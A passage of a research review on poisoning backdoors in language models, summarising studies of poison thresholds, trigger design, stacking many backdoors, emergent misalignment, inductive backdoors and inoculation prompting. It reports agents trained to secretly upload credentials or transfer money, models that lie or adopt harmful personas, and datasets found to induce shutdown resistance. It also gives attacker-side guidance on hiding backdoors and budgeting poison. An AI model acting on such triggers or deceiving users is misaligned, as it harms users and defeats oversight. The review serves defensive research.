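Producing gibberish or German is about as simple as a triggered behaviour can be. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that completes the user's task but, once the date reaches a chosen year, also uploads the user's credentials without mentioning it. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. They counted the backdoor as implanted if it worked on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

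Training never implanted the triggered behaviour with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but commonly did so from about 1,000. Again, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

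The clean data instead kept the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 models that learned the backdoor from at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When most of the examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 models stayed at or below 2%. An attacker who adds too many poisoned examples therefore risks revealing the backdoor.

The threshold of 750 to 1,000 examples is about ten times the 50 to 90 needed for switching to German. The experiments differed in model, trigger, training method and definition of success as well as in the complexity of the behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to complexity. Nobody seems to have varied complexity alone. Bowen and colleagues offer some evidence that more complex behaviours need more examples. Most of the GPT models they tested learned little or nothing of the insecure-code backdoor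 from up to 100 poisoned examples, while several picked up a strong political bias from the same number.

#### The trigger and its contrast with clean data

A trigger can also be hard to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers made of one to ten pieces of text that all had to be present. When the trigger had ten pieces, most training runs failed to reach the target even with 10,000 examples. The model has to learn not to react when only nine of the ten pieces are present, which takes far more examples than learning to react to one phrase.

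In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a file path worked much better as a trigger than a string that never occurs in ordinary text, even though nothing in the clean data competes with such a string. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 92.7% of prompts with the path and 10.5% of prompts with the string. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the path was part of what the user asked for, whereas the string sat in a block of background text beside an unrelated task. The style of the poisoned documents made an even larger difference. At the same poison rate and with the same file-path trigger, one style gave 92.7% and another gave 3.2%.

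The trigger does need to set the poisoned examples apart from the clean ones. Clarke and colleagues showed this with a model they had told to answer only in German. They had it continue lists of numbers, so its outputs contained no German. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, each in reply to a user called Michael. The copy never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists for users with other names or none to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. The effect disappeared when they removed the names from the data.

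So more clean data made the same poison stronger. The explanation that the team proposes is that, in the poisoned examples alone, the number task and the name always occur together, and the model can't tell which of them goes with the German-speaking source. Clean examples of the same task without the name settle the question. In a simplified statistical model, the strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of the full behaviour, is

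$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c stand for the model's reluctance to change its response to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to about 0.76. The term $c/n_p$ remains however much clean data there is, so a minimum amount of poison is still necessary. In the real experiment the minimum was about 500 examples.

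The claim that clean data makes no difference therefore mostly holds for unrelated data, but clean data of the same kind as the poison can help the attacker. This effect may not carry over to pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. In their runs, the backdoor weakened again when they added so much clean data that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, and poison is normally at least that sparse in pretraining on web text.

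### How far the 250-document result reaches

The result is solid for what the study measured, gibberish output at the end of pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Anthropic says much the same, adding that earlier work had found it harder to implant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safeguards. The pretrained models had also not yet gone through safety training, which can weaken or remove a backdoor.

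*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a single run that comes closest to testing a harmful behaviour at such low numbers. The run used 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, with the rare string as the trigger. For 1.4% of prompts, the finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens each, so they contained only slightly more text in total than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. A 1.4% success rate could still matter to an attacker with many potential victims, but the backdoor is far from reliable.

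The other large gap is that no one has published the experiment at full scale. The biggest model in the 2025 study had 13 billion parameters, and Beam's training set is about 90 times the size of the one used for that model. The trend across the sizes tested gives no sign that larger models will need many more poisoned documents, and the studies of model size suggest that they may learn from fewer. A developer would therefore be unwise to count on clean data to dilute the poison.

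Attackers must also get the 250 documents into a training set, which Anthropic considers their main obstacle. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of the pages in a large public web archive had comments. Of the comments the team inserted into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of one openly documented training set. Multiplying the three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success.

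At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which is feasible with automated tools. The team simulated the attack instead of posting on live sites, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, this removed the signal of gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The inserted comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would probably be too few.

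## How many triggered behaviours one model can hold

Each model in the 250-document experiments learned a single backdoor. An attacker who wanted to add to the long tail would need many, and the effort required would depend on whether backdoors in the same model interfere with each other.

An attacker can plant many triggers for the same behaviour, which makes it more likely that one of them turns up in use. They can also plant many behaviours with a trigger each, which would add to the model's range of rare behaviours. Researchers have mostly tested the first method, which is probably easier because every trigger produces the same response.

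### Three triggers for one wrong answer

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on ten tasks of about 500 examples each. They poisoned five of the tasks, three about sentiment and two about toxic language. The three triggers were two-word phrases such as "James Bond" and "Martin King", and each appeared in 150 falsely labelled examples, or 3% of the training data. They trained some models on one trigger and others on all three, then tested them on classification tasks not used in training.

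In Llama 3.2-3B, the trigger "James Bond" had an attack success rate of 89.45% when trained alone and 88.21% when trained with the other two triggers. Across the nine combinations of model and trigger, training the triggers together never changed the rate by more than 1.5 percentage points, and it raised the rate in six cases. Chance can account for differences of that size, since the rate was 86.76% when the team trained Llama on "James Bond" alone for another experiment.

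The models also gave the attacker's answer for about 20% of test inputs that contained "Tom Jerry", a phrase with no backdoor. So some of the successes would have happened without poisoning, though far too few to explain rates near 90%.

This is good evidence that a small model can hold three triggers, but all three led to the same kind of wrong answer, so they were unlikely to interfere with each other. Each trigger also had its own full set of 150 examples, so the experiment can't show whether a second trigger needs fewer examples once the model has learned the behaviour from the first.

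### Triggers that lie close together

A language model begins by turning each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, every token has a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the embedding space. Training tends to place tokens with similar uses near each other, so "James" should lie closer to "John" than to "gravel". A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

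$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the embeddings u and v point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues used this measure to find the 100 nearest neighbours of "James" and of "Bond" and paired them into new triggers such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". They sorted the new triggers by how close they were to the original and trained a separate model with each group. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama in per cent.

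| What the test input contained | "James Bond" trained alone | With the nearest neighbours (1–10) | With middling neighbours (11–50) | With distant neighbours (51–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.76 | 88.16 | 88.47 | 88.21 |
| Only "James" | 42.73 | 70.90 | 52.12 | 43.00 |
| Only "Bond" | 40.76 | 51.81 | 46.43 | 44.81 |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 43.72 | 86.43 | 65.32 | 45.73 |

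The neighbours hardly affected the complete trigger, which already worked well, but they made fragments of it much more effective. Closer neighbours had a larger effect. Extra poison can't be the reason, because distant neighbours also added poisoned examples and made almost no difference. The other two models showed much the same pattern.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues propose that the model learns one shared representation of the related triggers instead of memorising each phrase. This is plausible because embeddings give the model's later layers similar numbers for "Jim" and "James", so a change that makes the model react to one is likely to affect its reaction to the other.

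Whether this helps an attacker depends on what they want. A backdoor that still works when other words separate the parts of its trigger is more robust and easier to hide in a long prompt. But a model that gives wrong answers about most people called James will soon attract attention, so someone who wanted a hundred secret backdoors would do better to choose triggers that are very different from one another.

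### Several adversaries and one dataset

If poisoning a training set takes few resources, several people may do it independently. Most of the research on this possibility uses image classifiers, where the triggered behaviour is choosing a particular label. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, simulated up to ten adversaries, each using a different type of trigger to poison the same collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. In these simulations, triggers could coexist, overwrite one another or activate one another.

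The triggers coexisted when the model trained on all of them at once. Each of the ten adversaries poisoned a separate 1% of the photographs, or 500 images. On average, their triggers worked 98.5% of the time when all ten chose the same target label and 86.4% when the target labels were random.

Most of that drop came from two triggers, which worked only 52% and 42% of the time, while the other eight stayed above 88%. One was a checkerboard pattern and the other an altered version of it. Similar triggers may therefore reinforce each other when they share a behaviour and interfere with each other when they don't, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

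With less poison, success depended heavily on the type of trigger. When each adversary poisoned only ten images and all targeted the same label, the strongest trigger still worked 90% of the time and the weakest less than 2%. Li, He and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences in trigger strength rather than to interference.

Later triggers overwrote earlier ones when the adversaries acted one after another. A trigger of one altered pixel worked 91.85% of the time at first. Training the model on the next adversary's trigger lowered that rate to 40.95%, and training it on one more lowered it to 2.48%.

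In the same series of experiments, some triggers activated backdoors planted for other triggers. The Trojan pattern activated the backdoor for the Dynamic pattern 93.66% of the time, and the reverse happened 79.18% of the time. Attackers generate both patterns by optimisation, and the model processes them similarly.

In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why later backdoors displace earlier ones. They planted two backdoors with different target labels in an image classifier, one after the other. Adding the second weakened the first much more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Earlier research had found that a later backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve the first. The team argues that the model represents all triggers as similarly unusual inputs, so a new trigger with the same label confirms what the model has learned about such inputs, while one with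 a different label contradicts it.

An older study found strong interference even between adversaries who wanted the same label. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021), a lone attacker on a classifier of handwritten digits succeeded 95.3% of the time. Success rates fell to 55.0% and 51.1% with two attackers, and to between 5% and 13% with five, about what random guessing among ten digits would give.

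The attackers in that study split a fixed portion of the data, so as the number of attackers rose from one to five, each one's poisoned images fell from about 12% of the total to 2.4%. Dilution is unlikely to be the full explanation, because most triggers in the 2024 study worked well at 1%. The type of trigger may have mattered more. All the attackers used random coloured pixels scattered over the image, and a model might have difficulty distinguishing these triggers from one another or from noise.

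Datta and colleagues also let one of the five attackers double a setting that controlled both how many images were poisoned and how large the trigger was. That attacker's success rate rose from 13.3% to 98.3%, while none of the others exceeded 25%. When all five raised the setting to 90%, they all failed. Independent attackers may therefore partly protect a model by interfering with each other, but one attacker who controls all the poison can choose triggers and amounts that avoid this interference.

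### Many behaviours in one language model

Language models can do far more than pick one of ten labels, so experience with classifiers is only a rough guide. Apart from the models built for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest in finding hidden triggers, most published experiments have planted two to eight distinct behaviours in one language model.

The experiment closest to real pretraining tested two triggered behaviours. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a family of open French and English models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and deliberately included one trigger for switching from English to French and another for switching to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 poisoned texts spread through the training data, and the models saw each text once.

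| Model size | French trigger worked | German trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Different behaviours can therefore coexist in a model trained on trillions of tokens. The experiment doesn't show how few poisoned texts each behaviour needs, because the developers used about a hundred times as many per behaviour as the 250 that were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish.

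*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined French and German triggers planted during pretraining in models of three sizes. The two triggered behaviours are closely related, and the models could already write both languages. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, and the triggers acted largely through heads that the models already used to process French and German.

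A backdoor that triggers an ability the model already has needs little extra capacity, since the model only has to learn when to use it. But two backdoors that rely on the same components may be more likely to interfere with each other. Nobody yet knows whether harmful behaviours also reuse existing components.

Researchers have built models with as many as eight triggered behaviours, including changes of language, mood and capitalisation, for *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), a study of backdoor removal. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter agent on more harmful behaviours, including deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The triggers included the user's location, the network address and the language of the request.

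The team trained models with two, three or four of these backdoors each. It counted a backdoor as successful if it worked at least 95% of the time with the trigger and less than 5% of the time without it, and 30 of the 37 backdoors met that standard. Single backdoors usually met it or came close, so backdoors sharing a model may have interfered with each other somewhat. The team poisoned half of the training examples, so the result mainly applies to attackers who publish a complete model.

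Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had learned several together. Huang and colleagues trained another, unrelated backdoor into each model. This erased 56% of the backdoors that had been alone in their model, but only 36% of those that shared a model with others. The team suspects that the backdoors reinforce each other. However, most of the additional survivors had changed or weakened.

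Sometimes an old trigger began to switch on the new behaviour, so a cue for deleting a file might lead to a bank transfer instead. In the experiments with single backdoors, this became the usual response to the old trigger in 8 of 100 cases. Six of the eight involved two triggers of the same type, such as two languages. The design of the experiment probably encouraged this, because the poisoned examples taught the agent to announce all triggers of the same type with the same fixed phrase.

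#### Thousands of planted responses

Much larger numbers come from research on fingerprinting, in which a model's owner plants secret pairs of prompts and responses that help identify stolen copies. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 such pairs into one 8-billion-parameter model with little loss of general performance.

How many responses a model can absorb seems to depend on how far each one departs from what the model might have written anyway. When the team paired ordinary English prompts with random responses, performance suffered noticeably beyond 256 pairs. Responses that were unusual but plausible worked much better. To choose them, the team ranked the possible next tokens for each prompt by probability, set aside the most likely ones, which together accounted for about 80% of the probability, and picked one of the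 next three. During training, the team also kept pulling the weights back towards their original values and mixed in text from the original model.

A model planted with 8,192 triggered responses still gave more than 60% of them after fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions. As the team planted more responses, the share that survived fine-tuning fell, but the total number that survived kept growing.

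These results show how much a model can memorise, but a fingerprint is much simpler than a backdoor. Most of the fingerprints were a single-token reply to one exact prompt, whereas a backdoor has to work in any prompt that contains the trigger and may involve a series of actions. The owner also controlled the whole training process. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's data can't limit changes to the weights to protect the model's performance.

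### The budget for a hundred behaviours

The simplest assumption is that each behaviour needs its own set of poisoned documents, so if one behaviour takes 250, a hundred take 25,000. At the average length in the gibberish experiments, that is 42 million tokens, or only 0.016% of the largest training set in that study and 0.00018% of Beam's.

Getting that many poisoned documents into the training data would be harder. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, an attacker would have to try about 19 million pages instead of 190,000. A developer would also have a hundred times as many poisoned documents to come across. If the documents shared a template or a source, finding a few could expose the rest.

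Nobody has tested the addition at anything like this scale, and behaviours other than gibberish have had quite different costs.

| Behaviour | Poisoned examples for one | Total for 100, if costs add |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, learned in pretraining | 250 | 25,000 |
| Switching to German, learned in fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 5,000 to 9,000 |
| Secretly uploading credentials, learned in fine-tuning | 750 to 1,000 | 75,000 to 100,000 |

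A hundred backdoors like the unreliable one that took 2,500 documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* would need 250,000.

Fine-tuning datasets may be too small for behaviours that need more poisoned examples. If a hundred backdoors like the one that uploaded credentials take 100,000 poisoned examples, and stay well hidden only among at least as many clean ones, the attacker would need a dataset of at least 200,000 examples.

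Interference would change the sum. If $n_i$ is the number of poisoned examples that behaviour i needs by itself, and $c_{ij}$ is the extra number needed because behaviours i and j are in the same model, a slightly more realistic total for K behaviours is

$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{K} n_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}.$$

Simple addition assumes that every $c_{ij}$ is zero. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of behaviours, from 3 pairs among three behaviours to 4,950 among a hundred. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair required five extra examples. Three backdoors with 150 examples each would need 15 more than the original 450, a difference the Cambridge experiment could easily have missed. A hundred backdoors with 250 examples each would need 24,750 more, almost doubling the original 25,000. Finding no visible interference among three triggers is therefore only weak evidence that a hundred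 would not interfere.

Related triggers for the same behaviour might each need fewer poisoned examples than they would alone, and so might behaviours that use the same abilities. Similar triggers for different behaviours would probably need more, because the model would have to learn to tell them apart. An attacker can reduce that problem by choosing dissimilar triggers, but keeping them all distinct gets harder as their number grows.

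If capacity were limited, though, more poison would stop helping beyond some point. The fingerprinting results make it unlikely that a hundred simple responses would fill an 8-billion-parameter model, but a hundred complicated behaviours might strain a small one. As Nasery and colleagues planted more responses while protecting the model's general performance, the model gave each one a lower probability, and later fine-tuning removed a larger share. The limit for backdoors might likewise be gradual, with the model learning all of them weakly when there are too many.

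An attacker who wants many backdoors in one model doesn't need all of them to work. The success rate in the agent experiments was 30 out of 37. If that rate held for a hundred attempts, about 81 backdoors would meet the same standard, and the attacker could test for the failures once the model was public.

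## Triggers and behaviours that appear in no poisoned example

A fine-tuned model can do things that none of its fine-tuning examples show, because those examples change how it uses what it learned in pretraining. One narrow set of examples can therefore implant many behaviours, and sometimes a trigger that appears in none of them. Adding up the poisoned examples for each backdoor wrongly assumes that an attacker has to demonstrate every behaviour and trigger.

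### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests and answers. The answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment.

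The usual test is a set of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes the effect from a jailbreak because the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it stayed well behaved. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests either. Apparently, insecure code caused broad misalignment only when the training examples showed an assistant giving it to users who had not asked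 for it.

The second control turned out to produce some misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions like the classroom requests. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for the older GPT-4o.

In the version most useful to an attacker, the training examples showed the assistant writing insecure code when a trigger was present and secure code when it was absent. After training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but only when they contained the trigger. None of the training examples had demonstrated this behaviour.

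### Why narrow training spreads

A model can fit the insecure examples by learning a narrow rule about code, or by changing its general tendencies so that bad code becomes one of many likely results. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training has both effects to some degree. The general change shows up on any prompt, while the narrow rule depends on cues from the training data.

Many researchers describe the general change as a shift in persona, a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be summarised in a few words. Pretraining text comes from all kinds of writers and characters, and an assistant that slips security flaws into code resembles the malicious ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this explanation treats models too much like people. It proposes explaining the effect through the training data, by measuring the similarity between the model's internal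 representations of different texts.

On both accounts, the result depends heavily on the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied a good deal between test questions. They could partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers by looking at the original model's internal activity on the question alone.

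### Harmless facts and a missing trigger

The poisoned examples don't have to show any bad behaviour. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues taught a model outdated names for bird species. It then behaved as if it were the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar dataset that only matches numbers to cities, with answers such as "Danzig". A model trained on it produced German nationalist material unprompted, although the data contained none.

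Betley and colleagues also wrote 90 questions and answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his liking for Wagner. Each answer was harmless and none identified him, so a filter that checked examples one by one would probably not have removed them. Training on the full set led the model to adopt a Hitler persona and become broadly misaligned.

In a version with a trigger, the 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format, and the dataset also contained 3,000 ordinary examples, making the poison rate about 3%. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1. When the format was present, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the test questions. When the format was absent, they saw nothing unusual.

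The result slightly supports the idea that implanting a hidden loyalty would take few examples, since 90 is about as many as GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn to switch to German. But the model took on the persona in only a minority of answers, and the tests did not include a long task.

In these experiments the trigger was still in the data. Betley and colleagues went further with what they call inductive backdoors, in which the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. Their main example uses the *Terminator* films.

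Researchers fine-tuned a language model only on benevolent goals, the ones that fit the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the bad Terminator of the first film. That film is set mostly in 1984, and in it a machine comes from the future to kill a woman. In the second film, a machine of the same type comes back to protect her son. The model knew both plots from pretraining. The easiest way for it to fit the training examples was to answer as the Terminator, and its knowledge of that character included the opposite goals from the first film.

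No training example paired 1984 with a malevolent goal. A search of the data would find only good answers and no suspicious trigger.

In another case from the paper, quoted in readers' comments on Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), a model acted like Donald Trump in response to the number 45, although that trigger was not in its training data. Trump was the 45th president of the United States, so a model that had learned to connect other numbers with other presidents could have inferred the link. An attacker might also write poison as statements of fact, which demonstrate no behaviour.

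### Triggers that nobody planned

Mixing bad examples with harmless ones can also create triggers by accident. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the team changed "a road trip" to "a fishing trip" in a remark about being bored, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were. The model had learned to respond to mentions of the sea as well as fish recipes, and to give bad answers on subjects other than food.

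The same happened when the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When told to put its answer in a code template, it gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time, and still did so 22.3% of the time when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. On some individual questions, adding more insecure code made misaligned answers rarer, so even the direction of the effect would have been hard to guess.

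Further training on harmless conversations reduced misalignment more than mixing them into the training data. After 10,000 of these conversations, misalignment was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the code template.

Other triggers turn out narrower than expected. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a trigger that cited a numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to react to any citation of a technical authority with a section number, since that seemed a simpler rule to learn than one exact phrase. They tested 42 opening phrases of ten kinds, and the results pointed to a narrower rule.

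The instructions that accompany the training examples may partly determine how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on four behaviours, including flattering the user and mentioning goblins, under 15 different standing instructions, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. Behaviours learned under an instruction like "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear everywhere, while those learned under an instruction that put the model in a more unusual state tended to stay tied to it.

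To measure this, the team compared the model's average internal activity under each instruction with its activity under no instruction. The larger the difference before training, the less the behaviour spread beyond its instruction afterwards. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. If the same holds for poisoning, a behaviour whose trigger resembles everyday use is more likely to appear in ordinary conversations.

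### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use the link between instructions and behaviour for defence, through inoculation prompting. They put an instruction to behave in the unwanted way before the training examples, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, and leave it out when people use the model. Because the behaviour fits the instruction during training, the model's general tendencies are less likely to change. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning, and has begun to use it to train its Claude models.

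But the inoculation instruction can itself become a trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, nine of ten training runs largely suppressed the persona without a standing instruction. But when given the inoculation prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for uninoculated models.

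Other wordings also brought the persona back fairly often, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The rate varied widely between runs, from 0% to 90% for the instruction to be funny. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back. The breadth of the trigger therefore depends on details that a developer would have trouble foreseeing.

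In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (September 2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested a way to narrow it. Ordinary inoculation puts the same instruction before every example, so the model never sees how it should behave without that instruction. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of examples that the developer is confident don't contain the unwanted behaviour. These examples appear with varied instructions that do not ask for the behaviour, including some that forbid it. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, the trusted examples were 5% of the data, and the team repeated them until they made up 25% of training.

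The team tested six combinations of a model, a wanted behaviour and an unwanted one. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 100, for how strongly the unwanted behaviour appeared under instructions that did not request it.

| Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Training only on examples without the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
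| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Flattery and undue agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Writing in capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |

Stratified inoculation lowered the score in every case, but the score for financial advice was still about seven times as high as after training on good examples alone. For the three kinds of harmful advice, instructions with the same sentence structure as the inoculation prompt caused the most trouble. For example, the team trained with "You give reckless financial advice" and tested with "You give thorough financial advice".

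Emergent misalignment also fell. After training on harmful financial advice, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 76.0% with no inoculation, 28.5% with ordinary inoculation and 12.6% with stratified inoculation. For medical advice, the figures were 59.9%, 29.3% and 10.6%. Before this training, the models gave such answers 3% to 4% of the time.

The method does not remove the behaviour from the model. In the experiment on capitals, the exact inoculation prompt still scored 90.6, while other requests for capitals scored 14.0. The model still has something close to an ordinary backdoor with a fairly narrow trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues narrowed the trigger further by adding a password to the inoculation prompt and including examples that paired wrong passwords with good answers. The correct password then brought out the behaviour much more strongly than any wrong or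 altered one.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests an alternative to inoculation prompting that replaces the instruction with an adapter, a removable set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. In three experiments where inoculation prompting left unexpected triggers, the adapters left far fewer.

These methods are of limited use against deliberate poisoning. A developer must know the unwanted behaviour before asking for it in an inoculation prompt, and must be right about which examples are free of it. The behaviour's average score under unrelated instructions rose from 22.4 to 29.7 when 5% of the supposedly good examples contained it, and to 58.9 when half did. Poison that looks harmless could easily end up among those examples.

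### What generalisation adds to the long tail

Generalisation mostly gives an attacker more behaviours for each trigger, and some extra triggers related to the planned one. It is less useful for planting many separate backdoors. A defender who discovers a trigger can also elicit every behaviour that shares it.

The unplanned behaviours add to the rare failures, because many are seldom triggered and appear only some of the time when they are. Suppose that one request in a thousand mentions the sea and that 5% of the answers to those requests are misaligned. The fault would then affect one request in 20,000, and a tester who asked about fishing once would probably see a normal answer.

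A sceptic could object that these results are predictable, since anyone who knows the *Terminator* films might guess what the model would do in 1984. In an online discussion of *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, one author agreed that the example works partly because it is predictable, but replied that people will not generally know in advance which of a model's many associations a dataset will bring out. The author said the example was meant to prove that fine-tuning can produce the opposite of what the data teaches, and to encourage work on less obvious cases. The author added that another outcome had been equally reasonable. For instance, a model trained only on good behaviour might have stayed good in every year.

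*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) gives better evidence on whether a dataset's effects can be foreseen. The researchers used automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that each raise the rate of one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. Many look like ordinary training data. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

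The team showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The researchers named a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of trials. Guessing would have scored as high as 50%, because most datasets caused more than one behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, scored 86%. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, while guessing would have scored 12.5%.

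People are therefore poor at foreseeing these effects, but an attacker doesn't need to. The attacker can generate candidate datasets, train a small model on each and keep the datasets that work. Ye and colleagues searched with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets also raised the behaviour in all five other models they tried, which had up to 14 billion. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, the figure was 53%.

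However, each of these models trained only on a single dataset of about 150 examples, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker slipped those examples into a much larger training set. The increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same data again. The behaviours also had no planned triggers, so ordinary tests might catch them.

How strongly a behaviour spreads is easier to predict than which behaviour will appear. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or flattery in one subject and measured the same fault in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, the results lay close to

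$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects, but were much the same for most of the models. When the team predicted the rates for a model that they had left out of the calculation, the typical prediction explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice.

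Someone who has measured unsafe advice on both medicine and home repairs in a few models can therefore measure only one of them in the next model and use it to estimate the other. The formula does not help with a subject or fault that nobody has thought to measure.

An attacker who needs particular results, such as leaked credentials in one company's software, would still do better to write examples of them. Generalisation is more useful to an attacker who only wants a model to be untrustworthy in many obscure ways. Even that attacker would not know everything the model had learned, so a defender who seized the poisoned examples and questioned the attacker could not compile a complete list of triggers and behaviours.

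## What safety training does to implanted behaviours in experiments

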